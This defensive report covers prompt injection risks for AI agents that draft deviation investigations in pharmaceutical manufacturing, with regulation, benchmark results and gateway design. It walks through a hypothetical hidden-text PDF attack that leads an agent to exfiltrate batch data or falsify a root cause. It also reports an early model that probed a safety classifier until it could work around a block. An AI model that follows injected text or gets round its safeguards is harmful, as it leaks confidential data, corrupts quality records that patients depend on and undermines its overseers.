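# Operational security for language models and AI agents in pharmaceutical manufacturing

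## AI agents in a medicines factory and the rules that apply to them

Operational security for AI agents in pharmaceutical manufacturing means preventing language models, and the software around them, from leaking a manufacturer's data, misusing its systems or corrupting the records on which the release of medicines depends. It draws on computer security and on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules under which companies make and control medicines. Security engineers mostly want to know whether an attack succeeds, but GMP inspectors also want written evidence, produced before the system went into use, that the company's protections work as it claims.

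### How a medicines factory proves its work

In the United States, the GMP rules for finished medicines are in parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European Union has EudraLex Volume 4, a guide with chapters and numbered annexes. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates align their work, publishes a parallel guide. GMP covers the way a company works as well as the product. Under American law, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker's methods or controls do not conform to GMP, even when nobody has found a fault in the drug itself. Laboratories test only a small sample of each batch, so the evidence for the quality of the rest is in the records.

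Validation is documented proof that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. Staff write down the requirements, test the system against them and keep the results. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes the validated state as a claim about continuity, because past test results apply only while the system remains close enough to the one staff tested. Change control is the procedure for assessing, approving and, if necessary, retesting every change, so that staff can detect when the system is no longer close enough.

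Data integrity is the requirement that records can be trusted, which the industry summarizes as ALCOA+. A record should be attributable to whoever made it, legible, contemporaneous (written when the work happened), original and accurate. The plus sign stands for four later additions: complete, consistent, enduring and available. Electronic systems support this with an audit trail, which is a secure, time-stamped record of who changed what, when and why.

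The quality unit is the group with authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and product. Its members review a batch's production record before the company releases the batch. They also oversee deviations, which are departures from an approved procedure or an expected result. A deviation requires an investigation to establish what happened, why it happened, whether the batch is still fit for patients, and how to prevent a recurrence.

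### Agents, tools and gateways

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of text. By itself, it can only write. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call, such as searching records, writing a draft or sending an email. The agent chooses which tools to call and calls them to complete a task.

Ordinary software gives the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for instance a record search with a batch number. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces either another call or a final answer. An investigation might take dozens of these rounds. Many companies send this traffic through a gateway, a service that authenticates, filters, routes and logs all model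 or tool traffic.

Instructions and search results reach the model in the same stream of text. An outsider who can write some of that text can therefore try to give the agent instructions. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

### The example: an agent that drafts investigations

The following sections use one hypothetical example. A tablet manufacturer finds that a batch contains more moisture than its specification allows, and an operator opens a deviation record. An AI agent reads that record, the laboratory results, the relevant procedures and PDF files from the supplier of an excipient (an inactive ingredient in the tablet). The PDF files are a certificate of analysis for the delivered lot and the supplier's reply to an earlier complaint. The agent uses these documents to draft an investigation report in the quality system, and it can email the supplier to request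 a missing document. A member of the quality unit reads the finished report and approves or rejects it.

The company is invented, but real manufacturers already use AI to support deviation investigations and draft operating procedures, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*.

| What the agent handles | What it can do there | Who else can shape the content |
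|---|---|---|
| Deviation records | Search and read | Production and quality staff |
| Laboratory results | Read | Laboratory staff and instruments |
| Procedures | Read | Authors and approvers in the company |
| Supplier PDFs | Open and read | The supplier, and anyone who has broken into the supplier's systems |
| Investigation report | Write a draft | The human investigator and approver |
| Email to the supplier | Write and send | Nobody, unless the company adds a check |

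The supplier PDFs are untrusted content, meaning text, images or files that someone outside the manufacturer's control could have written or altered. Even an honest supplier's PDFs are untrusted, because an intruder in the supplier's mail system could add a paragraph to a certificate that still arrives from the usual address at the expected time.

Formulas and batch data are the obvious targets for an attacker. Deviation files hold process settings, yields and failed results, which a competitor could use and an extortionist could threaten to publish. An attacker could use the email tool to send this information outside the company.

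Attackers may also want to alter quality records, a less familiar goal that may be more harmful in this industry. For example, a supplier whose excipient arrived damp has a commercial interest in a report that blames humidity in the customer's warehouse. If a doctored report leads the quality unit to release a batch it should have rejected, that batch can harm patients. Even if the product is sound, the company now has a false record signed by an approver.

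An attacker may also want to use the agent's access to the quality system, the laboratory database and the mail server to reach other systems, and care little about this deviation.

Human approval of the agent's report controls what enters the quality record. However, the approver sees the report only after the agent has read the records and sent the emails, so approval cannot recover data that the agent has already sent out.

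### What draft Annex 22 covers

In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the first GMP text devoted to AI. The six-page draft supplements Annex 11, the existing annex on computerised systems. It applies to AI models in critical applications, which it defines as those "with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity".

The draft covers only models that are static, meaning they do not learn from new data while in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. A company can keep a language model static by freezing its parameters, but the model is usually not deterministic, because the software samples each next word, or part of a word, from a list of probabilities. Engineers can remove much of the variation by switching off sampling, but the model would still be out of scope. The draft excludes generative AI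 and large language models by name and adds that such models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

Manufacturers may use language models in non-critical applications, but people with adequate qualifications and training are always responsible for checking that the outputs suit the intended use, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. The annex's other principles, on test data, acceptance criteria and monitoring, "may be considered where applicable", which is much weaker than a requirement.

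The word "agent" does not appear in the six-page draft, but Drapeau points out that the draft still covers agents through the properties it defines. An agent built on a language model is generative, and an agent that can take a different route through the same task on two runs is probabilistic. On this reading, neither kind of agent belongs in a critical application.

It is hard to settle whether the deviation agent has a "direct impact". Drapeau distinguishes finding and summarising old deviations for a human investigator from determining the probable root cause, though a company might call both deviation management. The second task requires much stronger evidence, even if the model and the records are the same. A manufacturer could argue that the agent belongs in the first category because it only drafts and a person decides. An inspector could answer that the draft already contains a root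 cause, that busy approvers tend to accept what they are given, and that a tool with write access to the quality system directly affects data integrity. The draft annex has no clause that decides between these arguments. The manufacturer's argument seems to depend on the agent's security, because the claim of "no direct impact" would be very hard to defend if injected text could make the agent change an approved record.

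Human review also comes with conditions. Under clause 3.3, if a company has tested a model less because its output feeds a human decision, the description of the intended use should include the operator's responsibility, and the company should monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records and that, depending on how critical the process is, a person may have to check every output.

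Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, shows why monitoring matters in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. His client had built a tool that read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk class, which the quality team then approved. A periodic review compared results by site and found that one site's deviations were always classed as medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model gave events a lower risk class when their descriptions lacked words such as "sterile". Some of those deviations should have been high risk. Each classification had looked reasonable to the person who approved it, and the pattern became visible only when someone compared several months of results. No attack caused this error, but an attacker who wanted a lower risk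 class would have good reason to make the false result look equally ordinary.

### The dispute over the exclusion

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes of a meeting with industry associations on 4 February (EMA, 2026). The associations asked for a more flexible approach to AI in GMP, including the possibility of using language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on the points raised. The specialist publisher GMP-Verlag reports that many commenters, like the associations, wanted the guidance to consider a technology's intended use and how critical that use is, rather than categorically prohibit it.

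The best argument for allowing models whose output varies is that GMP has never required identical results. Drapeau gives the example of a potency assay that uses living cells. Its results vary naturally, and laboratories control it with defined performance limits, suitability checks and qualified analysts. People vary even more, and the industry manages this through training, procedures and a named person who is responsible for the decision. If regulators accept these kinds of variation, varying output alone is a poor reason to ban a model.

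Drapeau does not think that this settles the matter, though, because several of the draft's own controls are hard to apply to a language model:

- Test data must be independent of training data, but a manufacturer that buys access to a model cannot inspect what the developer trained it on.
- The draft calls for a record of the features behind each decision. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its answer that does not match the computation behind it.
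- Confidence scores should flag doubtful outputs, yet a model can give high probability to a fluent sentence that is false.
- The tested model should be under configuration control. With a hosted model the vendor may change the weights, the built-in instructions or the safety filters on its own schedule.

His fifth difficulty applies to AI of any kind. The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but most companies have never measured how often their human investigators make mistakes.

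These objections are stronger than the one about determinism. A company can measure variation by running the same case many times, but it cannot measure the effect of a vendor update it does not know about. Such updates are also the worse problem for a security programme, because they can change how easily an attacker can steer the model.

EMA's drafting group has been reconsidering the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's working group of GMP inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters had to decide whether the text could move away from this distinction and focus instead on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how far a manufacturer can reduce the risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already leans that way. According to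 Drapeau, its January 2025 draft guidance proposed a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined context of use.

EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence, with an open day for invited experts and a closed day for the drafting group. The workshop notice, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions that give a fair idea of the drafters' concerns. The drafters ask how reliably guardrails (technical checks placed around a model) can prevent or contain hallucinations, wrong recommendations and fabricated data, what happens to a guardrail when the underlying model changes, and what evidence would justify relying on one at all. They also mention uses in which a deficiency is hard to detect and has a large effect on the patient, and ask whether for some critical decisions no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

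Most of the questions concern errors that a model makes without outside interference. Security appears in the last group, where EMA asks whether Annex 22 needs wording on tampering and unauthorised access or whether Annex 11 already covers them. It also asks what risks arise when guardrails run on infrastructure outside the manufacturer's direct control. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) put cybersecurity and outsourcing last of the six topics, with 25 minutes for the presentation and 20 for discussion. The presenters on all six topics came from industry and professional associations. That suited a workshop meant to collect expert input, but the record of the open day is likely to cover industry's arguments better than opposing ones.

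### Where the two annexes stand

The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered the new Annex 22, a revised Annex 11 and a revised Chapter 4 on documentation. It closed on 7 October 2025. According to GMP-Verlag's *EMA*, the inspectors' work plan for 2026 to 2028 targets the fourth quarter of 2026 for all three.

For Annex 22 that target has probably slipped. In February EMA still expected the final document by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of its data steering group's 16 June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date. On 4 November Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft. For a manufacturer planning in December 2026, the July 2025 exclusion is therefore the published position, but there is good reason to think the final wording may differ.

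The Annex 11 revision matters at least as much, because Annex 11 applies to computerised systems whether or not they contain AI. The annex was last substantively updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, and was not written with machine learning in mind. Inspectors will continue to apply the 2011 text until the revision takes effect. These rules also matter outside Europe, because any plant that exports medicines to the EU has to meet EU GMP.

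### The Purolea letter

The United States has no counterpart to Annex 22, but it has an enforcement case. On 2 April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The letter followed an October 2025 inspection in which the investigator found insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

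A separate part of the letter deals with AI. The owner told investigators that the company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA treated the company's failure to review those documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures. The company had also shipped drugs without validating its manufacturing process. The owner said she had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never told her.

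If the company again uses AI in GMP work, FDA requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, has since stated the same position for manufacturers in general, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). How thorough the review must be remains open. If reviewers may check less as a tool proves more reliable, companies have a reason to build better tools. But unless FDA says this is allowed, reviewers who could be held responsible for a violation have little reason to check less.

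The case concerned unreviewed AI output. Nobody had attacked Purolea's software, and FDA made no finding about security. The agency did not disclose which product the company used, so the "agents" in the letter may have been plain chatbots with no tools. James Boiani, a regulatory lawyer who spoke to BioSpace, considers it a familiar, traditional enforcement action, except that software took the place of the missing people. For the deviation agent, the letter firmly supports the conclusion that, under FDA's reading, the final human approval is a legal duty of the quality unit, and the manufacturer cannot design a system that removes it.

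### What the regulators have written about security

The AI texts contain little on security. Draft Annex 22 has two clauses on familiar security controls. Clause 6.2 provides for access control and an audit trail on test data, and clause 10.2 provides for measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model. Neither deals with what an agent may read, which tools it may call or where it may send data. EMA and FDA jointly issued ten principles of good AI practice in January 2026. The headings listed in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* include a risk-based approach, data governance and life cycle management, but not security. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, states that uncertainty and a lack of AI-specific regulations were slowing adoption in manufacturing.

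None of these documents is a security standard for agents in GMP, and EMA's question about tampering suggests that its drafters had not yet decided where such requirements would belong. A manufacturer that wants to run the deviation agent has to base its protections on general GMP duties and security research, then justify them to an inspector who has no agent-specific clause to check them against.

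## How prompt injection works and how often it succeeds

A database can keep commands apart from data. When a web form passes a customer's name to a database, a careful programmer uses a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the name. The database cannot run the contents of that slot as a command. For years many websites lacked this protection, and attackers stole data by typing commands in the database language SQL into ordinary forms, an attack known as SQL injection.

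Language models have no equivalent of the slot that a parameterised query reserves for data. Instructions and documents reach the model in one stream of tokens (words or parts of words), and it predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, argues that a model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions, so developers should not expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query.

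A model usually follows the user and treats a document as material to work on, because developers train it on examples of that behaviour and the software labels each part of the input. But training only produces a tendency, which unusual wording can overcome, and the labels are tokens too, so an attacker can write convincing copies of them inside a document. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls this failure to separate instructions from documents "instruction boundary collapse".

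### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker types to the model and tries to override the company's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker, who may have no access to the system, writes something that the model will read while working for somebody else. Greshake and colleagues (2023) established indirect injection as a research subject, a year after the term "prompt injection" came into use. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

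In jailbreaking, a user tries to get around the developer's safety rules to obtain something the model should refuse, such as help with a weapon. Xu and colleagues class jailbreaking and indirect injection as separate threats but trace both mainly to the same boundary failure. They are very different problems for a manufacturer, because an employee who jailbreaks the deviation agent misuses access he already has, while an outsider who plants an indirect injection gains the use of an employee's access.

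A model that resists direct attacks may be less resistant to indirect ones. In OpenAI's safety tests, its GPT-5.6 models had low failure rates when attackers addressed them directly and higher rates when attacks came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### An attack on the deviation agent

An intruder could add a paragraph to the supplier's certificate of analysis in white text on a white background. A person who opens the PDF would see a normal certificate, but the agent's document tool extracts all text regardless of colour, so the model would receive the hidden paragraph along with the test results.

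The paragraph imitates a notice from the manufacturer's own quality system. It states that every investigation involving the excipient requires a comparison with earlier batches, which the investigator must send to a technical contact at the supplier. Before opening the PDF, the agent was going to read the laboratory results and write the draft. Now it searches the deviation records for other batches, copies their process settings and yields into an email, and sends it to the attacker's address. Then it resumes its task and drafts a competent report. Nothing in the log looks very strange, because searching records and emailing the supplier are both part of the agent's job.

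*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) followed injections through 950 runs of agents built on five models. Wang put a unique code in the injected text and checked whether it reached the model, survived in what the agent stored, was passed onward and took effect in an action. The injection reached the model in every run, so differences between models arose later. Claude dropped the injection when it wrote a summary to memory (no successes in 164 runs), while GPT-4o-mini carried it forward 53% of the time. With a DeepSeek model, attacks always succeeded through one channel but never through another. A manufacturer that tests its agent only with doctored PDFs may therefore learn little about how the agent handles doctored service tickets.

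An attacker who wants to corrupt the investigation itself doesn't need the agent to send data out or make an extra tool call. The hidden paragraph could name warehouse humidity as the established cause of moisture in this excipient, and the agent could repeat that in its draft. The paragraph may not even contain an instruction, since a false statement in a supplier's document can mislead a model much as it would mislead a person.

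*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes an experiment close to this case, in which injections were placed in the source documents that a model used to write compliance documents. Average attack success ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). GPT-4o was in between at 55.8%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, injections meant to override its instructions succeeded 0% of the time, those meant to leak data 2%, and those meant to suppress content 5%. Some other kind of injection must have worked considerably more often to bring the average to 10.7%. The experiment used synthetic documents, so its rates are better evidence of which models are easier to steer than of how often an injection in a real supplier's file would succeed.

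A factory has many other entry points:

- Anyone can write to a published email address, and an agent that sorts the inbox reads whatever arrives.
- Complaint narratives come from patients, pharmacists and distributors, sometimes through a public web form.
- Scanned certificates pass through text recognition, which may pick up print too faint for a person to notice.
- Service tickets contain notes from equipment vendors and contractors.
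- Shared folders collect files from all these sources, often with no record of where each file came from.

Text also moves between these places. If an operator pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into a deviation record, the record contains untrusted content under the operator's name, and the agent cannot detect that an outsider wrote it.

### The three conditions for data theft

An injection can steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The deviation agent meets all three conditions.

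| Condition | How the deviation agent meets it |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | It reads deviation records, laboratory results and procedures |
| Exposure to untrusted content | It opens supplier PDFs, and some internal records contain text from outside |
| A way to send data out | It writes and sends email |

Removing any one of these prevents the theft, but the third is harder to remove than it looks because data can leave by less obvious routes than email. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, could leak data without anyone sending it in a message.

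Removing the email tool would not protect the investigation report. To falsify the report, an attacker only needs the agent to read untrusted content and write a draft, and the agent's job requires both.

### What benchmarks and competitions have measured

Researchers often start with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Each test case gives a tool-using agent an ordinary task, plants an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, and checks whether the agent follows that instruction. AgentDojo does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a computer screen, and it does not check whether the user could have noticed the attack.

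Success rates on AgentDojo depend heavily on the attack, so testing a model only with plain injected instructions can make it look safer than it is. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reports tests of four models on 949 cases. For one model without defences, a plain injected instruction succeeded 3% of the time, an attack posing as an important message 38%, and the paper's new attack 55%. The new attack also steers the agent's final answer back to the user's task, and in 36% of cases it both succeeded and stayed hidden.

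Public competitions produce newer attacks, because participants keep adjusting them until they work. The AI security company Gray Swan ran one with British and American government institutes and several large developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario the attacker controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a file, and knew which harmful action to provoke. In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent took that action and its final answer didn't reveal it.

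Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools, such as the deviation agent (4.8%), than against coding agents (2.5%).

These rates understate the risk to a manufacturer in one respect, because they count only attacks that the agent also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment check. Emailing out batch data is a breach even if the agent reports it. The rates overstate the risk in other respects, because real attackers seldom see the agent's conversation or know which action to target. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn.

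Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successful attacks on all models rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker can therefore prepare an injection without knowing which model a factory uses.

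Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had $40,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 for the version that opened in October.

The company also tests new models itself and publishes the results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results at the tracker's launch in late 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models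 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% success rate against another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Given these results, both open-weight and hosted models have drawbacks for a medicines manufacturer. Running an open-weight model on the company's own servers keeps batch data in-house, and the company can freeze the model to prevent unannounced vendor updates. But open-weight models have generally been easier to hijack, and a frozen model keeps its weaknesses while attackers improve. A hosted model from a leading developer is likely to resist injection better, but the vendor may update it without notice, which makes change control harder.

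### System cards and the number of attempts

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The interpretation of these results depends heavily on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because almost all attacks fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. This effect protects weak models less. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a very small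 open-weight model made the injected tool call 86% of the time within three attempts and 99.6% within ten, and the attempts were close to independent.

A model's single-attempt attack success rate can also vary widely between tests. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in that benchmark but 0.5% of the time in the competition, which counted every attempt, including crude first tries. Both figures are valid, but a manufacturer cannot tell which of two models is safer by comparing one vendor's benchmark rate with another's competition rate.

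The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, compares Anthropic's models with rivals on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's competition, selected because they worked on many models. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark did best among other developers' models, with attackers succeeding 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested rival models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

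Anthropic also used attackers who refine their injections over many attempts. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
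| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in 150 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios is the more useful figure if an intruder can keep trying, for example by adding a new paragraph to each week's certificates. The success rate per attempt is more useful if the attacker gets only one chance. Neither figure gives the expected number of incidents in a factory, because that also depends on the number of attacks, which nobody knows.

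The coding results may overstate how well Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection, because Anthropic tested it with a Gray Swan automated attacker that had optimised its injections against earlier models. A public bounty, in which people attack the latest model directly, was still being prepared when the system card came out.

A good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in another. Claude Mythos 5 was among the strongest models on the 15-attempt benchmark, at 2.6%, but without safeguards it failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the benchmark but much better in the browser. None of these tests resembles a quality system with supplier certificates. VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differ in what they disclose about injection, which makes comparing developers even harder.

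### Filters, marking and training

An input filter is a separate program that checks incoming text before the model acts on it, and blocks or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. The simplest kind searches for known phrases. David C warns against relying on this because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters that use a trained classifier do better. In one set of results in *Will the User Ever Know?*, a detector cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 55% to 12%. Anthropic's filters reduced successful coding attacks on Claude Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, but made no clear difference in the company's computer-use test.

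The 0 of 129 result in the browser came from two layers of defense. A filter inspected incoming content and a classifier blocked dangerous tool calls, so an attacker had to get past both. The result is strong, although the attackers had only ten attempts at each scenario.

Filters also raise false alarms, and published injection results seldom report how many. Anthropic's tables show how many attacks got through with its filters on, but not how many harmless documents the filters flagged. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose an agent opens 1,000 outside documents a month, one of which contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. Staff would then see about eleven alarms a month, ten of them false. Filters may wrongly flag supplier documents more often than average, because these contain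 many legitimate commands such as "store below 25 °C" or "reject the drum if the seal is broken".

An agent may also try to get around a filter that blocks it by mistake. During Anthropic's internal use of an early version of Claude Opus 5, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change. The model ran the classifier locally and tested pieces of its input until it found what had triggered the block and could work around it. A filter in a factory should therefore run where the agent cannot reach or query it.

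Marking tells the model which parts of the text are untrusted, for instance by wrapping them in tags. Developers often add a written warning to ignore any instructions inside. Marking doesn't remove or block any text, so it causes few false alarms, and David C cites Microsoft research in which it made injection harder. But it works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, a defence that appears to be a written warning cut the success of the "important message" attack from 38% to 14%, but the newest attack succeeded 57% of the time with this defence and 55% without it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also reports that a warning made little difference to its very small model, which followed injected instructions within ten attempts more than 99% of the time with or without one.

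Developers can train the model itself to resist injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker through self-play and using its attacks to make OpenAI's models more resistant. Without any filter, the failure rate in the coding test fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Claude Opus 5, and training probably explains most of the difference. Training is no guarantee, though, since participants in Gray Swan's competition also broke SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection.

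Training a model to resist injection can also make it ignore instructions it should follow, which is the equivalent of a false alarm. This is a problem for the deviation agent because procedures are documents made up of instructions. The agent has to apply an approved procedure but disregard a similar sentence in a supplier's certificate, and it can do so only through the learned tendency that attackers exploit.

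All three defences look better against a fixed list of known attacks than against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested published defences with adaptive attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attacks can easily get past defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. A developer can honestly report 0% if the test includes only attacks that are older than the defence.

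*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that more capable models make better attackers. Gemini 4 Argon, the model with the best injection result in Gray Swan's tracker, was better than weaker models at rewording an injection so that the target did not treat it as suspicious. An agent that resists this year's attacks may therefore be less resistant to attacks from later models.

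### Whether the flaw can be removed

David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully fix prompt injection as they did SQL injection. Filters, marking and training all impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article's title suggests the opposite, based on Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

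The gains are real, and a manufacturer should consider them when choosing a model. They are consistent with David C's argument that attacks can become rarer but developers cannot rule them out. The browser result also depended on filters in Anthropic's product. A manufacturer that connects the same model to its quality system through other software does not automatically get those filters, and without them attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

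During validation, a company can test whether an agent stays below a maximum injection success rate for a specified set of attacks, but it cannot verify a requirement that the agent never follows injected text.

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using. Designers should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the agent can call, and should limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. Agent designs such as CaMeL follow this approach. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. By this standard the deviation agent is not ready for use, because anyone who can alter a supplier's certificate could use the agent to search the company's deviation records and send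 the results from a company email account.

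## The gateway between agents, models and company systems

Ordinary software can limit what a hijacked agent does only if the agent's traffic passes through it, and a gateway is meant to ensure this. But vendors use the word "gateway" for several different control points, so a company that has bought one of them may mistakenly believe it has them all.

A model gateway handles calls to language models. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, it usually stores the keys for every AI provider the company uses, manages users' permissions, routes prompts and responses, and tracks usage and cost. A tool gateway handles an agent's calls to company systems, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools to an agent and passing the agent's calls to those tools. A network proxy handles the remaining outbound traffic, such as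 web pages, file uploads and software updates.

The deviation agent needs a model gateway, a tool gateway and a network proxy. It requests the next step of the investigation through the model gateway and searches old deviations through the tool gateway. If its PDF reader tries to fetch an image from a website, only the network proxy can block the request.

Each control point shows only part of the activity. The model gateway can block a response that proposes an email to the supplier, but the email itself leaves through the tool gateway. The proxy can usually read only the destination's name, because the traffic is encrypted. To read more, the company has to install its own certificate on each machine so that the proxy can decrypt the traffic.

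### One request through the model gateway

After the agent opens the supplier's certificate of analysis, it needs the model to choose the next step. Most models keep no memory between calls, so the agent's software resends the instructions, tool descriptions, deviation record and laboratory results along with the certificate. By the end of an investigation, a single request may contain every record the agent has read.

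| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the caller | The agent's credential for the gateway | A known identity with its permissions | Another program uses a shared or stolen credential |
| Choose the model | The identity and the requested model | One approved model in a fixed version | A general name such as "latest" leads to an untested version |
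| Inspect and redact the prompt | The full text of the request | Text without secrets or unneeded names, or a refusal | The filter misses a password or removes a batch number that the agent needs |
| Attach the provider key | The redacted request | A request the provider will accept and bill | An intruder in the gateway copies the key |
| Forward the request | The request with its key | The provider's response | An altered address sends both to an attacker |
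| Inspect the response | Text or a proposed tool call | The same response, or a refusal | A harmful tool call looks routine |
| Log the exchange | Both texts, the identity, the model version and the filters' decisions | A record for investigators | The log becomes a second store of confidential data |

The agent's credential should work only at the gateway, so that a thief cannot use it directly with the provider. Choosing the model is partly a validation control. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, offers an automatic router that picks a model for each request. This can save money on general office work, but it would send the deviation agent's requests to models that nobody tested for investigations. Naming a fixed model version avoids this, and a deliberate change of version should lead to retesting.

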